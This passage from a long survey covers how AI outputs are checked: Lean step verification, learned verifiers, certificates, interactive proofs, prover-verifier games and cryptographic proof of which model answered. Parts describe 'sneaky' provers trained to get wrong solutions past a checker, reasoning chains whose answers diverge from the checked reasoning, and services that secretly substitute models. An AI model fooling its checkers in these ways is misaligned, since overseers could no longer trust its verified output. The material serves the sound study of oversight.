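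If the checker is sound, retrying is safe, and the practical question is how many attempts the model will need. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average for a loop that produces formally verified code in four stages. The model has to write the code, get it to compile, find statements that stay true on every pass through the program's loops, and satisfy an automated solver that checks the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, regardless of earlier attempts, and the model retries each stage until it succeeds. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is eight attempts when δ = 0.5.

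The mathematics is standard and correct for the average, but many runs take longer than average. At δ = 0.5, about 36% need more than eight attempts. The paper also gives a formula for setting time limits, in which the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. This bound is too low because it leaves out the many ways a run can pass one, two or three stages and still be unfinished. With the paper's constant, the formula puts the chance of needing more than 16 attempts at δ = 0.5 at around 0.01% at most, but the model's true figure is about 1.1%. The paper's simulations support the higher figure, with a 99th percentile of 17 attempts.

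Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials, all of which reached verification. They simulated these trials by drawing random numbers from the same four-stage model, which took about a tenth of a second in total. The trials confirm the arithmetic but can't show whether language models match the four-stage model's assumptions, a question the researchers leave to future work.

Iyengar's data suggest that a single fixed δ is a poor assumption. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but they solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. These tries were independent, with no feedback. In a real loop, an error message may improve the next attempt, or the model may repeat its mistake.

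Variation in difficulty also raises the average number of attempts. If δ is 0.5 for every task, the average is eight attempts. If δ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, the average δ is still 0.5, but the average number of attempts is about 22, since the hard tasks take 40 each. If δ is zero for even a few tasks, the loop never finishes on those and the average is infinite. Iyengar found 26 tasks, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 AI systems had solved. Given what OpenAI's audit found, some of those 26 may have tests that reject every reasonable solution.

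## Checking a model's reasoning step by step

A checker can examine each step of a model's written solution to a mathematics problem, whereas a test suite or answer key checks only the finished program or final answer. Checking the steps can expose a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake. It can also locate the first error in a wrong solution, so the model can resume from there instead of starting again.

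### From human labels to Lean

*Process supervision* trains a model on judgements of each step rather than only on whether the final answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made it widely known. For that paper, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A network trained on such labels, called a *process reward model*, scores every step of a new solution. People often use it to pick the best of several solutions to the same problem, and Lightman and colleagues found that step labels worked better than labels on final answers alone. But the score comes from another neural network, without reasons a user could inspect.

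Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, wanted evidence that anyone could check, so they turned to the proof assistant Lean. Their system handles each solution in three stages:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, with what the solution has already established as the premises and the step's result as the conclusion.
3. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks them.

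In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives an original price of $36. The Lean statement is, in effect, "if the sale price is 14.40 and is also 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36". Lean accepted a proof of this, which confirms the arithmetic. The proof does not check that "60% off" means 0.4 times the original price, which came from GPT-4o's interpretation of the problem.

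Each step gets one of four verdicts: it needs no check, GPT-4o couldn't translate it, the prover proved it, or the prover failed to. A failed proof doesn't show that the step is wrong, since the translation may be bad or the prover too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore score solutions instead of rejecting them outright. A very small neural network turns the sequence of verdicts into a score, and the system combines this with the score from a process reward model. It then returns the highest-scoring of five solutions. This gives users a better guess but not a guarantee, even though Lean's check of each proof is sound.

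Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems contained 43,652 steps. GPT-4o translated 30,809 of them (70.6%) into valid Lean. The paper gives 72.2%, which doesn't match its own counts. The prover proved 25,017 of the translated steps, so Lean confirmed 57% of all the steps. Whether a step was proved was only weak evidence of whether the final answer was right. Of the proved steps, 57% came from solutions with the right answer, compared with 40% of the steps whose proof failed.

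The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500.

| Model | One solution | Lean verdicts choose from five | Process reward model chooses | Both combined | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 87.8 |

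The combination was best for every model, but part of the gain probably comes from using two different scorers. When Liu and colleagues paired the process reward model with an ordinary model that scores whole solutions, Llama 3.1 reached 59.6%, solving two fewer problems than with the Lean version. Lean checking took about seven proof attempts per step, and they estimate that it needs four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model. The models date from 2024, so current ones would presumably translate and prove more of the steps.

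### Errors that disappear in translation

A statement can be valid Lean and still mistranslate the original step. GPT-4o-mini compared the 30,809 statements with the original steps and rated 80.9% as a good match and 18.6% as a poor one. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a worse result from another project, FormalMATH, in which checks on meaning rejected 60.7% of the valid Lean statements.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates university students' proofs into Lean. Human experts reviewed every step of 137 proofs from a linear algebra course to measure how often the system mistranslated them. It mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of the 117 wrong ones (19%).

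In 12 cases, the translating model had corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student who forgets to transpose a matrix may multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejects such a statement as malformed, so the translating model revises it until Lean accepts it, and the revision can remove the error. Translation is therefore least reliable on the incorrect steps that the checker is meant to catch.

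A person can catch some of these cases. LeanSide turns each Lean statement back into ordinary language, using a model that doesn't see the student's text, so students can compare the result with what they meant. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps. Someone reading a model's solution could make the same comparison, but would then become part of the trusted base. For testing translators, *FaithformBench* (2026) provides 12,784 reasoning steps, a version of each that a language model has altered, and four Lean translations of every version.

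### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps. The chance that all 50 steps of a solution are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If a step checker catches 90% of the errors and the model correctly repairs each one, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance that all 50 steps are right rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. To reach 99%, the checker would have to catch 98% of the errors.

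This calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the other steps, and that the checker is equally likely to catch every error, but real errors cluster. If the model errs in 2% of steps on half the problems and never errs on the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but 68% of unchecked solutions are fully correct instead of 60%.

The checker's misses can also be concentrated in one type of problem. If it catches every error on nine types and none on a tenth, it catches 90% of errors overall, and 96% of solutions end up fully correct. But on the tenth type, only 60% are fully correct, the same as without the checker.

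A checker that relies on translation also can't catch errors in steps it can't translate. If errors were spread evenly over the steps and the system translated 70.6% of the steps, as in Safe, only 86% of 50-step solutions would be fully correct even with a perfect prover. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because some untranslated steps merely repeat the question or sum up.

False alarms build up in the same way. LeanSide rejected 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, often because the student had used an approach its designers hadn't prepared for. At that rate, only about 13% of flawless 50-step solutions would pass.

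### Valid steps and a missing case

A solution can also pass every check and still be incomplete. Suppose a model has to solve x² = 2x and writes the following:

1. If x is not 0, dividing both sides by x gives x = 2.
2. Substituting 2 for x gives 4 = 4, so 2 is a solution.
3. The equation therefore has the solution x = 2.

Each step is valid, but 0 is also a solution of x² = 2x. The steps don't include the claim that 2 is the only solution, so a checker that examines them one at a time finds no error. To find the omission, the checker needs a statement about the whole answer, such as "x² = 2x exactly when x = 2", which is false at x = 0.

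In the LeanSide study, 24 of the 137 student proofs (18%) had only correct steps but were incomplete. The system tests for incompleteness by having a model combine the proved steps into a proof of the original theorem, which Lean then checks.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) says that most checking schemes miss such omissions, and classifies the schemes by what gives their verdicts authority.

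| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's word | Nothing |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the problem or code | The output fits the rule |
| L2 | A known answer or other independent evidence | The proposed answers are right |
| L3 | A program that can fully decide one property | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, across the domain |
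| L5 | A check that works for any property | Impossible |

In one of Yin's experiments, a model answered 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem (L2) revealed no error, but computing all the solutions (L3) showed that 0 was missing.

Yin rates Lean's check of the proofs in Safe as L4, but rates the statements that Lean checks as L0 because a language model writes them and nothing independent confirms them. The shirt example and the mistranslated student steps are consistent with the L0 rating. SelfCheck, in which a language model checks its own steps by regenerating them and comparing the results, is L0 throughout.

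The levels rank verdicts by their source, not by how often they are right. Yin's system for checking mathematics solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems in three runs, while a language model on its own solved all 20 each time. The ratings are also one author's judgement, based on abstracts alone for 11 of the 17 papers. Language models that repeated the ratings without seeing Yin's answers agreed with Yin only moderately.

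### How many examples a learned checker needs

Lean can't express every kind of reasoning. The alternative is to learn a checker from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples this takes. In the simplest case, the learner has to pick a good checker from a list of N candidates, one of which is perfect.

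Suppose each example is a random solution with its first wrong step marked, if it has one. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistake on the examples. A candidate that errs on at least a share ε of solutions survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any such candidate survives is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the learner needs about

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

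examples. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,700.

This average-case guarantee covers only solutions like those in the examples. A model that revises its work after every rejection produces different solutions, and may keep revising until the checker accepts a faulty one. Balcan and colleagues therefore also set the stricter goal that, on most problems, the checker accepts no faulty solution, however the model arrived at it.

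If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the same formula applies. Any step that departs from these solutions can serve as an example of an error. However, the checker rejects any valid solution that its teacher didn't know.

If problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one random solution for each, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to N, the number of candidate checkers, instead of its logarithm. For example, the possible solutions to a problem might fall into a million groups, with every solution in one group wrong and all others right. Each candidate checker rejects a different group. A correct example shows that the solutions in its group are right, which eliminates only the candidate that rejects that group.

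After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups could still contain a wrong solution. A checker that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least 250,000 of these groups, so the chance that it accepts a wrong solution is at least one third. A learner can avoid this by accepting a solution only when every candidate checker still consistent with the examples accepts it. This is always sound, but it rejects many correct solutions until the learner has seen enough examples.

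The million groups are a worst case. If the candidates differ only in which of 20 rules of inference they allow, there are still about a million of them (2²⁰), but the learner can allow a rule as soon as it appears in a correct solution. The number of examples needed then grows with the number of rules rather than the number of candidates. The number needed for soundness therefore depends heavily on what the candidates have in common. These results also assume that one of the candidates is a perfect checker, which nobody can confirm for a neural network.

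### Accepting a few errors to avoid many rejections

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum, Fragkia and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that paper, allows solutions to arrive in any order and to depend on the checker's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first wrong step. The paper counts soundness mistakes, where the checker accepts a wrong step, separately from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one.

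A checker that starts with N candidates and follows the majority of those still surviving makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For a million candidates, the limit is 19 mistakes. A checker that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only when every surviving candidate accepts it, and with a million candidates it wrongly rejects 999,999 correct solutions in the worst case while it learns.

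Between these extremes, Balcan and colleagues let the checker make up to k soundness mistakes. The total number of mistakes is then no more than the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ N,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For a million candidates, the limits are as follows.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
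| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| No limit | 19 |

Permitting a single soundness mistake reduces the worst-case total by more than 99.8%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, because a wrong rejection usually leads to one more attempt, whereas a wrong acceptance lets the model build on the error.

Step checking can also greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time writes a fully correct solution about once in 1,024 attempts. With a perfect step checker, it needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all. Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned checker can give a similar improvement. Their system outputs "I don't know" if no proposal for the next step passes within a set number of tries, and it never returns a wrong solution if the checker makes no soundness mistakes.

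Their result requires the model to have a reasonable chance of continuing correctly from every correct beginning, so a step that is true but leads nowhere has to count as wrong. They also show that the checker should train on the model's reactions to the checker's own verdicts, because records of a perfect checker don't include what the model does after a wrong rejection. A checker trained only on those records can accept far more errors.

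### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes a chain of reasoning and then an answer. Checking the chain helps only if the answer agrees with it, but the model samples both token by token, and nothing guarantees that they agree.

Wadhwa and colleagues measured the mismatch with BEAVER. They took ten prompts each from their toxicity and secure-code tasks and sampled 50 reasoning chains per prompt from two reasoning models. For each chain, BEAVER bounded the probability that the answer would pass. They called a toxicity chain safe if it decided to refuse the request, and a secure-code chain safe if the code it drafted passed the security check. They called an answer risky if the upper bound on its probability of passing was below 90%.

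| Model | Task | Safe chains | Safe chains with a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

A decision to refuse was therefore a useful signal. When a toxicity chain didn't refuse, the answer was risky 58% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 51% for the Qwen model.

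In the secure-code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the chain stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then included that line. The draft passed because it was unfinished, so the figures don't show that the models switched from a secure approach to an insecure one. Someone who read only the chain would still have missed the risk.

The outcome of one chain also doesn't reliably predict the outcome of another on the same prompt. On nine of the ten secure-code prompts, the DeepSeek model's answer was risky after some chains and safe after others. All these percentages are rough because each task had only ten prompts.

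Formal proofs can depart from the written reasoning too. In an experiment in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model had to write its reasoning in ordinary language and then give a complete Lean proof. Only 13.77% of its attempts passed on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on another. The proofs that Lean accepted were typically a single command, such as a call to Lean's automatic simplifier, and had little in common with the reasoning above them. In those cases Lean confirmed the conclusion but not the model's written steps.

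## A transformer that proves its own answers

A short proof is enough to check some answers, without following the reasoning that produced them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to supply such a proof each time. A few lines of ordinary code check the proof and never accept a wrong answer.

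### A certificate for one answer

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. The certificate is a pair of numbers, 4 and −5, for which

18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198.

The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 18 divides both 252 (14 times) and 198 (11 times). So 18 is a common divisor, and it is the greatest one because any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18.

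A wrong answer has no valid certificate. The number 9 divides both 252 and 198, but it has no equation of this kind, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18. The number 36 does have one, 36 = 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but it doesn't divide 198. The same argument works for every pair of numbers, so the checker's false acceptance rate is zero.

A program that returns a certificate with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. The extended Euclidean algorithm is a long-established one for this task. It divides the larger number by the smaller one, then keeps dividing the previous divisor by the remainder (here 54, then 36, then 18) until nothing is left over. These steps also yield the 4 and the −5. The checker needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, without repeating those steps. It works equally well if the certificate came from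 a neural network or a guess.

### Proofs that take the form of a conversation

In an *interactive proof*, the checker asks questions and uses chance to make bluffing difficult. Suppose a wedding guest says that two wines taste different, but the planner can't tell them apart. She secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, then asks the guest which it is. If the wines are identical, the guest can only guess, and the chance of getting twenty glasses in a row right is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row should therefore convince the planner that the wines are different, even though she still can't taste the difference herself.

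The party that answers the questions is the *prover*. Write F(x) for the correct answer to input x, and y for the answer that the prover claims. Amit and colleagues define the checker's two properties as follows:

- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets the checker to accept F(x) with probability 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover, every x and every y other than F(x), the checker accepts y with probability at most s.

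The number s is the *soundness error*. It is zero for the common-divisor checker and about one in a million for twenty glasses of wine. "Every prover" includes one that has unlimited computing power and has read the checker's code.

Both properties are worst-case guarantees about the checker. A trained model can have only an average-case guarantee, which the paper calls *verifiability*. It is the probability β that the checker accepts the model's answer for an input drawn from a stated distribution. Since the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model's answer is correct with probability at least β − s. If the inputs shift to much larger numbers, the model may fail to prove most of its answers, but the checker will still accept a wrong one with probability at most s.

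### Training a model to write certificates

Amit and colleagues trained a network with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They used three methods.

*Transcript Learning* starts from proofs that the checker accepts, which the Euclidean algorithm can produce in any quantity. Given each pair of numbers, the model learns to predict the correct answer and its certificate one token at a time, as a language model does. In a proof with several rounds, it would learn only the prover's side. This training rewards the model for reproducing one particular certificate, although the checker would accept others, such as 18 = 9 × 198 − 7 × 252. The chance of an exact match is therefore a lower bound on verifiability, and raising it pushes verifiability up.

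In *Annotated Transcript Learning*, the model also writes the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm before the certificate. A simple program removes these steps before the output reaches the checker, so the check doesn't depend on them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model learns by attempting proofs that the checker accepts or rejects, so it needs no ready-made proofs. It must already produce an acceptable proof some of the time, or it has nothing to learn from. Unlike with the leaky test suites discussed earlier, training can't reward a wrong answer.

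The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the checker rejected 39.7% of the answers, though only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct but had a faulty certificate. A network can evidently learn to give correct answers without learning to prove them reliably, even when the proof is just two more numbers.

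Writing out the steps closed most of the gap. These models proved answers for more pairs than the Euclidean algorithm can finish in the number of steps they wrote, so they did more than carry out those steps. Training one took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the run with verifier feedback took over a month. The paper gives three different starting points for that longer run (60.3%, 40% and 48%), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

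The model trained on answers alone was right slightly more often than any of the others. It makes about two mistakes in 1,000 answers, but the user can't tell which answers are wrong. Of 1,000 answers from the annotated model, about 960 are certainly right, and the user knows to treat the other 40 with caution.

The 96.0% depends on how the researchers chose the numbers. They made small numbers common, so about a quarter had a single digit. If every number up to 10,000 had been equally likely, 90% would have had four digits, and the model would probably have proved fewer answers.

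Nobody needs a network for this task, because the Euclidean algorithm always gives the right answer along with its certificate. The experiment matters as evidence that a network can learn to supply certificates. Each new task would need its own checker and, with these methods, its own trained model.

### Which problems have such proofs

Many problems have certificates that are easy to check. A proposed solution to a set of equations is its own certificate, because the checker can substitute it into the equations. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) combines certificates with interactive proofs for calculations on matrices. Formal mathematical proofs, which a proof assistant checks, are certificates too.

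Interaction greatly extends the range of problems whose answers can be proved to an efficient checker. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with an efficient checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player has a winning strategy from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The strategy has to cover every possible reply, so it could be far too long to check if written out in full.

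The theorem relies mainly on *sumcheck*, a method for checking a very large sum without adding it up. For example, suppose a prover claims that the values of g(a, b) = a + 2b + 3ab add up to 9 over the four combinations in which a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the values for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result as a formula in a, which is 5a + 2. The checker confirms that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
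2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 10. The formula gives 52, so g(10, 0) and g(10, 1) should add up to 52.
3. The prover sends g(10, b) as a formula in b, which is 32b + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 42, which do add up to 52.
4. The checker picks a random value for b, say 4. The formula gives 138. The checker then works out g(10, 4) for itself, also gets 138, and accepts.

If the prover had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random value of a the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong number. The prover then has another false total to defend, and the checker's own calculation exposes it at the end. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. If it picks each random value from a trillion possibilities,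 a false total survives with probability at most one in ten billion. (Real versions use the remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers from growing.)

The theorem is less useful in practice than it may seem, because it allows the prover unlimited computing power, and an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time. A language model can't prove who wins at Hex if it can't work out who wins. *Doubly-efficient proofs* avoid this problem by requiring the honest prover to run in a reasonable time and the checker to be much faster still. They exist for a narrower range of problems, including those that many processors working in parallel could solve in a few steps. Interactive checking has also been implemented in working software. For example, *iSMC* (2026) describes interactive certification for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can reach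 a forbidden state.

### Questions without a defined answer

All of these definitions start from F(x), the correct answer. They can be extended to questions that have several correct answers or accept approximate ones, but there must be a criterion for which answers are acceptable. No such criterion exists for which centrepiece suits a wedding best, so soundness is undefined for that question. Whether the hall has a walled garden has a correct answer, but it can't be computed from the question's text.

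A partial solution is to prove that an answer follows a published rule, which Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call *proof-carrying output* in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. In one of their case studies, an AI system returns a tax calculation with a proof that the amount follows from the taxpayer's signed documents under the published rules. Tools such as the proof assistant Rocq can check these proofs. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic fingerprint of the question, the answer, the proof and the checker's version in a log that nobody can rewrite, so an auditor can later confirm what the user relied on. Avni and colleagues exclude ordinary prose, false information in the documents and mistakes in the rules from the guarantee. For example, the proof will still pass if a taxpayer signs a statement that leaves out half their income.

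*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers tasks that require asking a person or looking something up, such as having a lawyer judge every passage of a long contract. IP = PSPACE doesn't cover these tasks, because its proof turns the whole computation into a formula, and there is no formula for a lawyer's judgement. An earlier proposal, *debate*, has two models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge. That can work, but it assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi instead want a single model to convince a checker who rarely consults the lawyer.

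No method can do this for every task. If one false judgement among thousands can change the result, the checker would have to repeat them all. The researchers show that it is possible when the task is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements can't change the result. If that share is 1%, a dishonest model has to falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change the result, and 300 random spot checks would miss this less than 5% of the time. The model must also prove that it asked the right questions and combined the judgements correctly.

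A contract is a doubtful candidate, since one disastrous clause can ruin it. The paper suggests adding redundancy to make the result more robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. But if three people judge each clause, a dishonest model can hide the disastrous one by falsifying two judgements, however long the contract is.

### Checkers that learn

Another option is to train the checker. In a *prover-verifier game*, one network learns to write convincing solutions and another learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a small model, the checker, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to play two roles, rewarding the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the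 checker and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They repeated both steps for several rounds.

Over the rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though nobody had trained the model on their reactions. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose mistakes grew subtler. The checker has no proven bound on its soundness error. Kirchner and colleagues could only measure how well it withstood the attacks they tried, and someone may find a better attack.

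Making solutions easier to check also reduced accuracy, an effect called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy in that experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They propose dividing the work between a *solver*, which learns only to get the right answer, and a *translator*, which rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check without changing the answer. When the solver is wrong, training penalises the translator for making the solution convincing.

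On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with its translator. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. This comparison may overstate the remedy's benefit, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of its poor result. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

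### People who question a model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a person in the checker's role and allows for human mistakes. In its main example, a language model outputs the claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every condition that must hold, such as "these two sessions share a speaker, so they must not overlap", then checks a random sample of them against the records.

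Suppose the list has 100 items and the organiser performs each check correctly at least 90% of the time. If there is a clash, a random check exposes it with probability at least 0.9 × 1/100, so a faulty schedule passes one check with probability at most 0.991. Reducing the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5% takes 332 passed checks in a row. Each extra check also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake.

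Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, at the same error rate, would miss a clash 1% of the time. Random checks save work only if a mistake shows up in many places. Sumcheck has this property because a false formula disagrees with the true one at almost every point the checker might pick. Matrix multiplication has it too, because multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones reveals a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication once.

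They haven't yet tested people. In simulations, one language model questioned another until it accepted or rejected the answer, without any of the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers and 67% of its correct ones, counting only cases in which Sonnet never changed its answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Its approval there didn't indicate that an answer was right, so questioning a model at length can't replace checks with a known chance of exposing a mistake.

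### Proving which model answered

Cryptography offers a different kind of proof, which shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. Users of an online service can't see which model is answering them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who alters the text before it reaches the user.

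The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the user's prompt gives exactly this text. The proof therefore ensures that test results for the named model apply to the model that answered, which makes an average-case guarantee more useful. It doesn't show that the text is true, and it will still be valid if the model invents a birthplace.

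*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system for open-weight models, based on sumcheck. Ordinary inference isn't repeatable enough for an exact proof, because rounding depends on the order of additions, as the experiment with the Feynman prompt showed. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof applies to this version, whose most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. The effect on answers may be much smaller. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

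One graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds to produce the proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. Across the models and lengths Solberg measured, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents and takes up about 135 megabytes. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Older or less specialised systems are much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a far smaller model, took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

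Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, keeps the weights hidden. According to Solberg, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes each. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Anthropic's team proved the protocol sound in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out, so those programs still have to be trusted.

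A weaker guarantee can take much less computation than a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then reveals only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with an earlier system took 388 seconds. A single check may miss a substituted model, so the method suits auditors who can query a service many times. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a substitution, 100 independent checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching a provider that substituted the model every time.

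## AI-written mathematics checked in Lean

A formal proof is a certificate that can be millions of lines long. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's model Claude. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct the next day. Nobody could have read it in that time, so they relied on Lean's check.

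### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every value in a programming language has a *type*, such as "whole number" or "text", and a type checker rejects a program that uses text where a number belongs. Lean has a much richer set of types, in which each mathematical statement is a type and a proof of it is a *term* (an expression) of that type. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that the term has the right type.

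A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives the example "there is a natural number n with n² = 4". A proof of this statement pairs a number n with a proof that n² = 4. In Lean, the proof is ⟨2, rfl⟩, where "rfl" makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they match. Lean would reject ⟨3, rfl⟩ because 3² is 9.

Longer proofs combine shorter ones. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that the number has that property.

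People rarely write long terms by hand. Instead, they or an AI model write *tactics*, commands that build the term. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished term. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells audiences that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his tactics. An AI model doesn't need to be trusted either, because the check is the same whether the model understood the proof or guessed it.

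Lean is based on type theory, but most mathematicians learned set theory as the foundation of their subject. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them by citing a 1997 result by B. Werner. Werner translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

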